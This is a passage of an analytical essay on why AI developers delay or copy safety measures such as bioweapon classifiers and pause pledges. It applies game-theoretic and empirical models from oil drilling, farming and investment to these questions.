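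Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR was also the only evaluator with the highest level of access, and SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needed Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

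Some competitors may not want to follow. The Los Angeles Times reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected that under Amodei's wider plan "a handful of the most powerful labs" from one country would agree on the standards. Cohere's framework scored lowest in the SaferAI evaluation, at 8%, but his objection raises a difficulty for this view. A leader can choose measures that suit its size and products, and a smaller company may then refuse to copy them for reasons that have little to do with safety.

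### When leaders step back

Followers can also copy a leader that weakens its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed language from its policy implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, Williams and Freund explain, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and later whenever a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people had nonetheless understood the language as an unconditional promise.

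Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but changed its policy on stronger ones it has not yet adopted. Previously, it started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that if one company slowed down while the evidence was still ambiguous, others would mostly see it as raising a false alarm.

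The new policy also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and want other companies to make the same promise. But if every leading developer promised only to match the others, none would have to go first, and they could all remain in the equilibrium where every firm waits.

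By mid-2026, the retreat extended beyond Anthropic. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases citing what competitors might do. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

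Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. The Index's main findings do not show whether this happened, because they don't record which company changed its pledge first. Some retreats came before Anthropic's, since Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in frameworks from before February 2026. For instance, xAI's draft framework included specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 did not.

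The Future of Life Institute also found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked measurable limits or independent audits. The grades depend on how the experts weighed the evidence, and predate the programmes for embedded evaluators.

### Copying without checking

The first companies to follow Anthropic in adopting frameworks and embedded evaluators did so before any results had shown that these measures worked. Copying them early need not be bad, because the public benefits sooner if they work. The danger is that once every company has adopted them, nobody will check whether they do.

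Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, models how this can happen with a new tool at work. A manager wants her workers to test the tool before they use it. A good tool raises their output, and a bad one reduces it to zero. The manager can't see who has tested the tool. She can only replace workers whose output fails, and the more she replaces at once, the more each replacement costs. A worker tests the tool only if

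$$(1-\pi)(1-\varepsilon)\,\gamma v \ \ge\ c + s w$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the tool is good, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the test is wrong, $\gamma$ is the chance that a worker whose output fails loses the job, and $v$ is what the job is worth. On the right, $c$ is the cost of testing, $w$ is a bonus for using the tool, and $s$ is the chance that the test is negative, in which case the worker gives up the bonus.

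Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool has a 20% chance of being bad and the test is right 90% of the time. The job is worth 100, the test costs 2, and the bonus is 10. A worker will test the tool only if the chance of losing the job after a failure is at least 26%. The manager can credibly threaten this when few people use the tool. When nearly everyone does, replacing them all would cost too much, so the threat isn't credible and nobody tests. Even a worker who learns that the tool is bad will keep using it, because using it earns a bonus and isn't punished.

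Tenev applies the model to the pricing formulas that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis and to workers' use of generative AI, so the model covers safety measures only by analogy. Developers are the workers, and the regulators, courts and customers who might punish them are the manager. A developer whose unusual filter fails will take the blame alone. If all the leading developers use the same kind of filter and it fails, each can say that it followed industry practice, and a government would find it hard to shut them all down. A company can therefore adopt a filter to protect its reputation and have little reason to find out whether the filter works.

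Some of the scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this explanation. Six of the twelve companies score 10% or less for checking that their safeguards remain effective, and ten score 10% or less for letting outsiders repeat the tests. None promises to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow them all to lower their standards together. But a small company may lack the staff for such checks, or may run some that it leaves out of its framework. Anthropic kept testing its classifiers after adopting them, as the shadow deployment of December 2025 shows.

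The analogy is weakest for safeguards against rare disasters, because in the model a bad tool soon reveals itself when everyone's output collapses.

Tenev notes that the problem would disappear if one worker tested the tool and shared the result before the others decided. An early adopter could do the same for the industry by publishing its safeguard's cost and evidence of whether it works. Another remedy is to announce who will be punished first, for example the most senior worker in any group that fails. That person then has a reason to test the tool no matter how many others use it. A regulator could similarly announce that if a widely used safeguard fails, it will start by investigating the largest developer that uses it.

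## Whether a firm can learn by watching another

A firm can free-ride on a rival's trial only if it can see how the trial turned out and the result also holds for its own products. Both conditions are assumptions in most models of waiting. They are more realistic for an oil company watching a well on the next tract than for an AI company watching a rival install a filter.

### What an outsider can see

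A firm watching another company may be able to see that the company has adopted a safety measure, what results it got when testing the measure, or whether harm fell afterwards. The firm often knows one of these things without knowing the others.

Adoption is usually the easiest thing to see, because companies like to announce it. But it can mislead a firm that takes it as a sign that the measure works. Anthropic and OpenAI probably prepared their 2025 biological safeguards in parallel, so neither company's decision was much evidence of how good the filters were. Economists who study farmers face the same difficulty, because neighbours who plant the same crop may have copied each other or may have the same soil and weather.

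Measurements, such as the published figures on Anthropic's first classifiers, are more useful, but they may not transfer to another company. A classifier that adds 5% to the cost of running a large model adds 50% if the model costs a tenth as much to run. Refusal rates also depend on what customers ask. A bioweapon filter will seldom affect a chatbot that sells train tickets, but it could constantly block legitimate questions from a laboratory equipment supplier's customers.

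A cautious company would most like to know whether harm fell, but that is also the hardest thing to find out, even for the company that runs the filter.

### How much evidence a fall in harm requires

Suppose that 1% of AI services suffer a serious incident each year, and that a filter would cut this to 0.5%. A researcher compares services that have the filter with services that don't. By the usual convention, the researcher accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the two yearly rates are $r_1$ and $r_2$, each group needs about

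$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\big]}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

deployment-years, where a deployment-year is one service in use for one year. Here $n$ is about 4,700. The researcher would expect about 47 incidents in the group without the filter and half as many in the other. Ten developers with one service each would take 470 years to supply just one of the groups.

| Yearly rate without the filter | Yearly rate with it | Deployment-years needed in each group |
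|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Detecting the effect of even a filter that prevents nine incidents out of ten would require about 1,100 deployment-years in each group, far more than a few leading developers can provide.

The same arithmetic helps explain why developers publish test results and not outcomes. To learn whether a filter cuts the success rate of attacks from 10% to 5%, a laboratory needs about 430 attempts with the filter and 430 without it, which it could probably run in a day.

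A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the yearly incident rate is $r$, the chance of no incidents in $n$ deployment-years is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so $n$ deployment-years without an incident rule out only rates above about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Thirty services that run for a year without an incident could still have a true rate of 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 incident-free deployment-years.

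Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares AI with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Flight records alone can't show that a design meets this target, because that would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Navaie does not propose the same target for AI, because AI lacks the base rates, well-defined ways of failing, and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful.

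These calculations also make learning look easier than it is, because they assume that somebody notices every incident, that the rate stays constant, and that the two groups of services are otherwise alike. In practice, the developers most likely to install a bioweapon filter are those with the most capable models, which may attract more attackers. These developers may also look harder for misuse and so record more of it. A rival that compared the raw numbers could conclude that the filter had increased misuse.

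### What secrecy changes in the filter game

In the two-firm filter game, the follower always saw the leader's result. Suppose it now sees the result only with probability $v$ and otherwise has to rely on what it believed before. For the filter with an even chance of working, waiting while the rival adopts is then worth $1.8 + 1.35v$, which is more than the 2 from adopting immediately only if $v$ is above about 0.15. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm adopts at once with probability

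$$q = \frac{0.2}{1.35v}$$

If $v$ falls from 1 to 0.5, this probability rises from 15% to 30%, and the chance that neither firm starts falls from 73% to about 50%. Secrecy therefore speeds up adoption of a promising measure, because a firm gains less by waiting.

Being able to see another firm's result has the opposite effect when the filter probably won't work. If the filter has only a 25% chance of working, the first firm to install it loses 0.5 on average (0.25 × 10 − 3). A follower that sees the result gains an average of 0.9 × 0.25 × 7 = 1.575, while one that doesn't see it won't install the filter and gains nothing. If $v$ is the chance that the follower sees the result, the trial is worth $-0.5 + 1.575v$ to the two firms together, so it is worth running only if $v$ is above about 0.32.

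Even with full visibility, neither firm would run this trial for its own benefit, because the leader bears the loss and the follower gets the gain. If the follower paid the leader 1, for example, both would be better off. With $v$ at 0.2, however, the follower's expected gain is only 0.315, less than the leader's loss, so no payment could make both better off.

The threshold for $v$ is even higher if results transfer poorly between firms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the filter does for the follower what it did for the leader, and that otherwise it has an independent 25% chance of working on the follower's model. After a successful trial, the follower puts the chance that the filter will work on its own model at 62.5% and expects to gain 3.25 instead of 7. Before the trial, the expected value of seeing the result is now 0.73, so $v$ must be above about 0.68 for the trial to be worthwhile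 for the pair.

More openness can raise $v$, but only for results that the leader itself is able to observe.

### Oil wells in the Gulf of Mexico

Some of the best field evidence on firms waiting for one another comes from offshore drilling. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. An exploratory well took about three months and cost about $1.5 million. Only about half of the explored tracts earned any revenue.

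Hendricks and Porter divided the five-year lease into 20 quarters and calculated, for each quarter, what share of the tracts not yet drilled got a first well. The share rose briefly, fell until the 12th quarter, rose slowly again, and then jumped to a peak in the 20th, just before the leases ran out. Companies never explored about one in four tracts, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million (in 1972 dollars) for each of those leases.

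The formula for $q$ in the original filter game also gives the drilling rate in their model. An average tract was worth $3.65 million after costs, so a quarter's delay at 1% interest cost a company about $37,000. If a neighbour drilled first, the company had an even chance of avoiding a $1.5 million dry well, an expected saving of $750,000. Each company should therefore drill in any given quarter with a probability of only about 5%, and two neighbours have about a 15% chance of both waiting until the last quarter. The model also predicts that 25% of tracts will never be drilled, close to the actual 24%.

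A single owner of both tracts would instead have either drilled one immediately and used the result to decide about the other, or drilled neither. Oil and gas prices, another possible reason to wait, hardly moved for most of the period. In areas with ten or fewer tracts, however, drilling ended before the fifth year about 65% of the time. Hendricks and Porter think companies may have coordinated where there were very few tracts. This matters for AI because there are so few leading developers.

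Oil companies could see much of what their neighbours did. Drilling rigs were visible, and a company that found oil could not hide it for long because it had to drill more wells to extract it. Rivals could estimate the amount of oil only roughly, from annual royalty payments. At first, the companies that had bid most for their tracts were the most likely to drill. Later, companies relied more on what had happened on nearby tracts.

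Oddly, companies seemed to respond more to the number of wells their neighbours had drilled than to the number that had struck oil. Hendricks and Porter suggest that news of a find may have arrived later than news of the drilling, or that areas differed in ways their data did not capture. If news did travel slowly, even oil companies sometimes had to go by a rival's decision to drill before they knew whether it had found oil.

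Offshore drilling resembles the choice of an AI safeguard in that the firms were sophisticated, trials were expensive, and one firm could learn about its own prospects from another's result. But drilling a well gave an answer in three months, so the study supports the free-riding view mainly for questions about a safeguard that a trial can answer about as quickly.

### Farmers and their neighbours

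Farmers are less like AI companies, but researchers can observe many more of them. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) used a nationally representative survey that followed rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were new. Not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to planting them. Farmers' earnings from the seeds rose with their own experience and also with their neighbours'.

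These farmers had to learn how to use the seeds as well as whether to use them. Olken (2008), in *Technology Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, gives the formula for how much uncertainty remains about the best method:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\rho + \rho_0 S + \rho_v \bar{S}}$$

$\rho$ stands for what the farmer knew at the start, $S$ for his own experience and $\bar{S}$ for his neighbours' average experience. $\rho_0$ and $\rho_v$ measure how informative his own and his neighbours' experience are, respectively. A farmer sees a neighbour's field less clearly than his own, so a neighbour's trial teaches him less. For example, if the extra noise from watching at a distance is three times the natural variation between plots, he learns as much from one trial of his own as from four by neighbours. In Foster and Rosenzweig's data, farmers' own experience did matter much more than their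 neighbours'.

Farmers planted less of the new seeds when their neighbours owned more assets and so could be expected to try them. Foster and Rosenzweig interpret this as free-riding. *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?*, a later study of hybrid rice, interprets it the same way and describes farmers with richer neighbours as more likely to delay and watch. In simulations that Olken summarises, learning from neighbours raised farmers' profits but slowed adoption.

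The researchers also had to rule out the possibility that everyone in a good village prospered, whether or not they learned from their neighbors. They looked at farmers who did not use the new seeds, whose profits should not have depended on the village's experience with them. Those profits did seem to depend on it when the researchers compared different households at one time, but the effect disappeared when they followed the same households over time. Anyone who looked for learning among AI companies in a single year's list of adopters could also mistake shared conditions for learning, and would have far fewer companies to check the result with than the researchers had farmers.

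Classifiers are like the seeds in one respect, because a developer that copies a published design still has to find the settings that suit its own model and customers. Watching a rival saves it only some of that trial and error, so it has less reason to delay using one.

In *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, Bandiera and Rasul (2006) studied how farmers' decisions to plant sunflowers, a new crop there, related to the choices of their family and friends. Farmers with few adopters among their family and friends were more likely to plant the crop if one more person did, but those who already had many became less likely to plant it with each additional adopter. Farmers who already knew more about the crop depended less on what others did.

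A plausible explanation is that a few adopters give a farmer encouragement and know-how, while many adopters tempt him to wait and watch. The pattern does not prove this, because a farmer who still hasn't planted a crop that most of his friends grow may have land that doesn't suit it. If the explanation is right, free-riding should be a bigger problem among deployers, who may have hundreds of similar companies to watch, than among the few leading developers.

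Both studies had to infer what farmers learned from one another. Olken also describes work by Conley and Udry on pineapple growers in Ghana, who told the researchers which people they talked to about farming. Growers changed how they used fertiliser in response to those people's results, especially bad ones, and inexperienced growers responded most. Growers also gave more weight to farmers about as wealthy as themselves, perhaps because those farmers' results were more likely to apply to their own farms.

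In experiments in Kenya, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson ran fertiliser demonstration plots on some farmers' land, which raised those farmers' later use of fertiliser by 10 to 17 percentage points. Farmers who received only a starter kit, without the explanation, responded about half as much. The researchers also invited some of the farmers' friends to discuss the results, and the effect on these friends was initially about as large but faded faster. Other neighbours did not change their behaviour. Only 46% of farmers could say what their neighbours had planted.

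Most of these farmers did not know what was growing next door, even though a trial in a field is about as visible as a trial can be. Farmers learned when somebody brought them together and showed them the results. By analogy, a company that only announces a safeguard may teach its rivals very little, even when it has nothing to hide.

### What AI developers publish and share

AI developers publish some of what another firm would need to learn from them. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers report costs, refusals and the results of simulated attacks. All these figures come from Anthropic, and low scores for replicability in SaferAI's review of safety frameworks suggest that outsiders can seldom repeat such tests.

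Research papers on safety have a similar weakness. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack study of its main claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties. Navaie read the papers alone, and ten is a small sample. As with incidents, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be up to about 28%, even though none of these ten did.

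Some developers share information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. The agreement could let these six see results that remain hidden from everyone else, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and almost all deployers. It could also discourage free-riding if members who contribute nothing receive nothing, but outsiders don't know whether it has such a rule.

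In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released. This helps with the problem of transfer, because running the same test on two companies' models shows directly whether a finding about one holds for the other. Felstead cautions that the exercise covered only public models. Each company had already decided which safeguards to launch with, so the results could influence only later decisions.

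### Legal and commercial limits on sharing

Competition law may discourage closer cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

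An agreement only to exchange test results would probably get this more lenient treatment. The legal risk grows when companies also agree on how to act on the results. Felstead sees a considerable risk in a contract under which developers pause work after a model fails a safety test, because a court could view it as a restriction of output. A developer would face little legal risk if it paused on its own initiative, and none if a law required the pause. An agreement to set minimum prices for safer models could be illegal even if it were meant to fund safety research.

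The cost of running a filter is among the most useful things a follower could learn, but it is sensitive information for rivals to share because it partly determines their prices. A developer can publish the figure in a paper without making an agreement with anyone, so publication may be legally simpler than a private exchange.

Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter cooperation even if the companies would win. State attorneys general and private parties can sue as well as federal agencies, and private parties bring most antitrust cases. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. But the Forum's agreement and the joint tests went ahead under existing law, so antitrust cannot explain why companies share so little about measures that don't involve prices or output.

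Commercial secrecy probably explains part of it. Hendricks and Porter similarly had to explain why oil companies coordinated much less of their exploration than the law allowed. One likely reason was that a company would have had to reveal how it interpreted its seismic data, and so lose an advantage in future auctions. A developer that explains exactly how its filter works may likewise reveal how it trains its models or what its customers do with them. Navaie adds that researchers who adopt stricter disclosure standards before others do may put themselves at a disadvantage, so everyone would prefer that someone else try openness first.

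Sharing results can also create a security risk. A list of the attacks that got past a bioweapon filter would be the most useful evidence for a follower deciding whether to install it, but also the most useful to an attacker. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to balance openness against security and commercial confidentiality. A private exchange between developers may be the only safe way to share the most sensitive results, but deployers and smaller developers outside the exchange would still have to decide without them.

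## When waiting lasts and when it ends

In the two-firm filter game, the wait lasts at most one period, partly because both firms give the filter a 50% chance of working. If they put that chance below 30%, neither would ever start using it, and if they put it above about 81%, neither would wait.

### Three ranges of belief

Let $p$ be the probability that both firms assign to the filter working. The filter still costs 3 and is worth 10 if it works, and next-period payoffs still count for 0.9 of their value. A firm that adopts at once expects to gain $10p - 3$. A firm that waits while its rival adopts will buy only after a success, so it expects to gain $0.9 \times 7p$, or $6.3p$. The last two columns of the table show the mixed equilibrium.

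| Chance that the filter works | Gain from adopting at once | Gain from following a rival | Chance that each firm adopts at once | Chance that nobody starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.58 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 2.21 | 3% | 94% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.15 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 4.10 | 37% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 5.04 | 93% | 0.5% |
| 0.85 | 5.5 | 5.36 | 100% | 0 |

When $p$ is below 0.30, neither firm adopts, because adopting loses money on average. Between 0.30 and about 0.81, each firm would rather follow but is willing to go first if it must. The upper limit is 3/3.7, the value of $p$ at which $10p - 3$ equals $6.3p$. Above it, both firms adopt at once, because failure is too unlikely to justify waiting a period.

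In the middle range, the wait ends without outside help, because a firm that gives up waiting for its rival will adopt by itself. Below 0.30, the wait doesn't end, because no firm runs a trial and so the firms' beliefs stay the same.

Some of the trials that never happen would have been worth running. A single trial gives two firms a joint gain of $(10p - 3) + 6.3p$, which is positive when $p$ is above about 0.18. If five firms can use the result, four of them follow, and the joint gain is positive when $p$ is above about 0.09. So for any belief between 0.09 and 0.30, five firms would jointly gain from a trial that none of them will run. At 0.25, for example, the leader would lose 0.5 and the four followers would gain a total of 6.3.

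### Why more firms do not help

A larger industry has more firms that could run the first trial, so the trial might be expected to come sooner. In the mixed equilibrium it comes later. With $p$ at 0.5, a firm is willing to leave its choice to chance only if there is a probability of about 15% that at least one other firm will start. That figure is the same however many others there are. One rival has to supply the whole 15%, whereas nine rivals need to supply less than 2% each. The chance that none of $n$ firms starts in the first period is

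$$0.852^{\,n/(n-1)}$$

This is 73% for two firms, 82% for five and 84% for ten, and it approaches 85% as the industry grows.

The loss from delay grows much faster. If one of ten firms led and nine followed, they would gain 30.35 in total. In the mixed equilibrium each still expects only 2, or 20 in total, so the loss is 10.35, compared with 1.15 for two firms.

The original game forces a decision in the second period. Without that deadline, firms that have all waited face the same choice again, with the same odds. Two firms then wait 2.6 periods on average before anyone adopts, and ten firms wait 5.1. After five periods, there is a 20% chance that neither of the two firms has adopted, and a 41% chance that none of the ten has.

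These figures depend on the firms being identical. Real companies differ, and a bigger industry is more likely to include one that is unusually confident or especially worried about its reputation. If each firm independently had a 10% chance of being eager enough to adopt whatever the others did, at least one firm in a group of ten would adopt 65% of the time, compared with 19% in a group of two. The other firms would then have even more reason to hold back, but the first trial they are waiting for would probably come early.

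Companies also differ in what they know, but in the filter game they share one belief, so they learn nothing from a rival's inaction. If each had run private tests, a rival's inaction would be a clue that its tests had gone badly, as it was for the oil companies that let their leases expire.

### Learning from who has invested

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies firms that learn only from one another's decisions. Its motivating case is a recession in which every firm waits for a sign of recovery, and the only sign would be another firm's investment. *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* (Nica, 2011), a set of London School of Economics lecture slides, goes through the argument.

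Of $N$ firms, $n$ receive an opportunity to invest. A firm knows whether it has an opportunity but not how many others do. Opportunities are more common when returns are high, so having one is evidence that returns are high. Investing is irreversible and yields $v(n)$, which rises with $n$ and is negative when $n$ is small. Each period, every firm with an unused opportunity can invest or wait. It sees how many firms have invested so far, but not how their investments turned out.

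After any history of investment $h$, let $V(h)$ be the expected return from investing at once. Let $W(\lambda,h)$ be the value of waiting one period and then deciding for good, before discounting, when every other firm with an opportunity invests with probability $\lambda$. If $k$ of them invest, the waiting firm updates its estimate and invests only if the return still looks positive:

$$W(\lambda,h) = \sum_k \Pr(k \mid h)\,\max\{V(h,k),\,0\}$$

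$W$ rises with $\lambda$ whenever the news could change the firm's decision. Seeing no firms invest is strong evidence that few have an opportunity if firms invest readily, but weak evidence if they seldom invest anyway.

In the only equilibrium in which all firms follow the same strategy, there are three possibilities:

- if $V(h)$ is zero or negative, nobody invests, nothing more comes to light, and investment has stopped for good;
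- if $V(h)$ is at least as large as the discounted value of waiting one period to learn $n$ exactly, every firm with an opportunity invests at once;
- otherwise, each invests with the probability $\lambda$ that makes investing and waiting equally good, so that $V(h) = \delta W(\lambda,h)$.

Now suppose two developers are considering the filter, and both start out thinking it has a 20% chance of working. Each runs a private in-house test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. One good result raises the chance to 50%, which makes adoption worth 2. Two good results would raise it to 80% and make adoption worth 5. A good result and a bad one would cancel out, returning the chance to 20%, and adoption would then lose 1.

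A developer with a good result thinks it equally likely that its rival's was good or bad. If it waits, it will see the rival adopt with probability $0.5\lambda$ and can then follow for a gain of 5. The indifference condition is therefore

$$2 = 0.9 \times 0.5\lambda \times 5$$

so $\lambda$ is about 0.89. If the rival does nothing, the developer lowers its estimate from 50% to 26%. Adoption would now lose 0.4 on average, so it abandons the filter, even though its own test was encouraging.

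When a filter works, there is about an 8% chance that neither developer uses it. If each developer adopted it whenever its own test result was good, the chance would be only 4%, because both tests would have to be wrong. Being able to watch each other doubles the risk of missing a good measure and does not raise the average profit of a developer with a good result, which is still 2.

### How quickly firms can react

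In this model, a period is the time a firm needs to see what others have done and respond. In the example, developers delay only if payoffs keep more than 80% of their value from one period to the next. If they react too slowly for this, waiting loses too much value, so every developer with a good result adopts at once and the risk of missing a working filter is 4%. If they react very fast, $\lambda$ falls towards 0.8 and the risk rises to 13%.

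Chamley and Gale prove that all investment ends within $N$ periods, because the process stops unless at least one new firm invests in each period. If periods are very short, the process ends almost immediately. Fast reactions therefore shorten the time firms take to decide and make a mistaken collapse more likely. An AI company can learn of a rival's announcement within hours but may need months to build a classifier into its products, so its effective period is probably longer for classifiers than for published policies.

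When there are very many firms, almost none invest at first. As the number of firms grows, each one's probability of investing shrinks towards zero, and the number that invest in a period settles into a pattern that no longer depends on the total. Once a noticeable share of the industry has invested, the remaining firms can work out the true state of the market, and investment surges. If that share is never reached, investment collapses. If firms are also very patient, they almost never make a bad investment together, but they can still abandon a good one.

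The bias towards underinvestment comes partly from assuming that only some firms can invest. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2004 model by Chamley in which every firm can invest and each receives its own evidence about the return. That model has several equilibria and no general bias towards underinvestment. It may fit AI developers better, since any of them could install a classifier.

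New evidence also makes a permanent mistake less likely. In a 1994 model by Caplin and Leahy, also in the survey, firms keep receiving private evidence while their projects run. Many firms may end their projects at about the same time after a long quiet period, but by then they have enough evidence to choose correctly. A developer that keeps testing a filter it has not deployed is in a similar position. A developer that closes the project after its rivals stay silent is instead in the situation Chamley and Gale model.

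### Sudden waves

Firms can also be too quick to copy others' adoption. In an information cascade, each firm copies earlier firms and ignores its own evidence. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' simplest model, firms decide in a fixed order, each with one private test. If the first two adopt, the third does so even if its own test was bad, because two apparent good results outweigh one bad one. The fourth firm therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is every firm after it. If each test is right 70% of the time and undecided firms toss a coin, the industry ends up copying the wrong choice about 25% of the time, whether it has twenty firms or a thousand.

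*Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades* (Zhang, 1997) models firms that choose when to act as well as what to do. The quality of information varies between firms, and each firm knows only the quality of its own. Each sets a limit on how long it will wait, and better-informed firms set shorter limits because they have less to learn from others. No firm acts until the best-informed firm reaches its limit. When it acts, the others realise that it must have the best information, and they all copy it immediately.

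From outside, an industry like this would look undecided for a long time and then suddenly unanimous. The unanimity would be weak evidence, since all the other firms would be following one firm's judgment. If that firm's tests are right 80% of the time, the whole industry is wrong 20% of the time. If the next two firms' tests were right 75% and 70% of the time, pooling all three results would give the right answer about 85% of the time, but nobody uses the other two.

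A firm also benefits from being known to have poor information, because nobody expects it to move first and it can wait without discouraging others. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when rivals can see how much a firm spends on gathering information, the firm has a reason to spend less. A developer with a small safety team could benefit in this way by making it clear to larger rivals that it will not go first.

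*Strategic delay and information cascades* (Cartwright, 2015) qualifies Zhang's result, showing that when firms choose between two investments, as in his model, a cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. Firms still delay strategically in the corrected version, so a long period without investment is a more reliable prediction than a sudden rush to invest.

### Waiting that lasts by mistake

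In 1929 a German doctor, Werner Forssmann, secretly pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm and into his own heart. Others had used the method successfully on animals decades earlier, but doctors widely believed it would kill a person. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, uses the story to introduce a model in which everybody hopes for a volunteer.

In Wagner's model, the first firm to invest reveals to everyone whether the investment is good. Firms start with private evidence, as in Chamley and Gale's model, but they can also learn from a rival's result, which makes waiting more valuable. A firm can plan to invest after a certain time if nobody else has, or plan never to invest.

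Sometimes one firm is so well informed that its inaction would discourage every other firm, even one whose own evidence is as favorable as possible. Suppose two developers both start out thinking the filter has a 50% chance of working. Developer A's test is right 90% of the time, and developer B's only 60%. If A's result is good, A adopts the filter at once and B sees the outcome. If A's result is bad, A does nothing, and B infers that the result was bad. Even if its own result is good, B then puts the chance that the filter works at 14% and gives up.

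One time in ten, A's test will wrongly show that a working filter fails, and then neither developer will ever use it. If B couldn't watch A, it would have adopted the filter whatever its own test showed, because a bad result would have lowered its estimate only to 40%. At 14%, a trial is no longer worth running if only two firms can benefit. It would be worth running with five firms if the other three had no evidence of their own, but each firm would wait for another to run it.

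That is one of several equilibria. If a firm would be willing to invest even after its worst possible evidence, as B would here, the less informed firm may eventually go first, the reverse of Zhang's order. A well-informed firm with good news loses a lot by waiting, so it waits only if its rival is likely to move soon. The rival therefore has to move at a faster rate, and each day it does nothing reveals more of the little it knows. In the long run the rival is certain to invest, whether or not the project is good, and it bears most of the cost when the project is bad. Wagner notes that the industry as a whole can then invest too much.

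When firms are about equally well informed, there is an equilibrium in which their beliefs converge. Each firm takes the others' continued waiting as bad news, so they all gradually become more pessimistic. The chance that any of them will ever invest keeps falling, and total investment is too low. Adding firms makes each one more reluctant to invest, but it also means that more firms might have good news. Under some distributions of evidence, adding firms makes their collective decision less accurate.

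Leading AI developers might resemble Wagner's equally informed firms, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. But his firms get news only from each other's behaviour. A developer can also learn from academic tests, attacks on its own models, or asking a rival, and any of these could stop the slide into pessimism.

### Measures that pay only if others adopt

Firms can also delay adopting a measure that they all know works. This happens when the measure is worth adopting only if enough other firms use it. Each firm then needs to know what the others will do, and another trial would help little.

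Suppose two developers could both start marking AI-made images in a shared format. Marking costs each of them 3, and is worth 5 to each if both do it and nothing if only one does. If each knows that the other wants the format, either can start and rely on the other to follow. Otherwise, a developer needs to be more than 60% sure of being followed before it will start. If each thinks there is only an even chance, starting would lose it 0.5 on average, so both may wait for years even though both want to switch.

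This agrees with a general result in Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). The benefits of a common standard can trap firms in an inferior one if they are unsure about each other, but not if they have identical preferences and complete information. Farrell and Saloner call this outcome "excess inertia" and examine how far firms can solve the problem by talking. In the example, a believable statement from one developer that it would follow is enough, and is much cheaper than a trial.

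When firms have to switch gradually, the early ones have a further reason to hesitate. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) finds that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. But an industry can also switch too readily, because the firms that switch may leave users of the old standard stranded.

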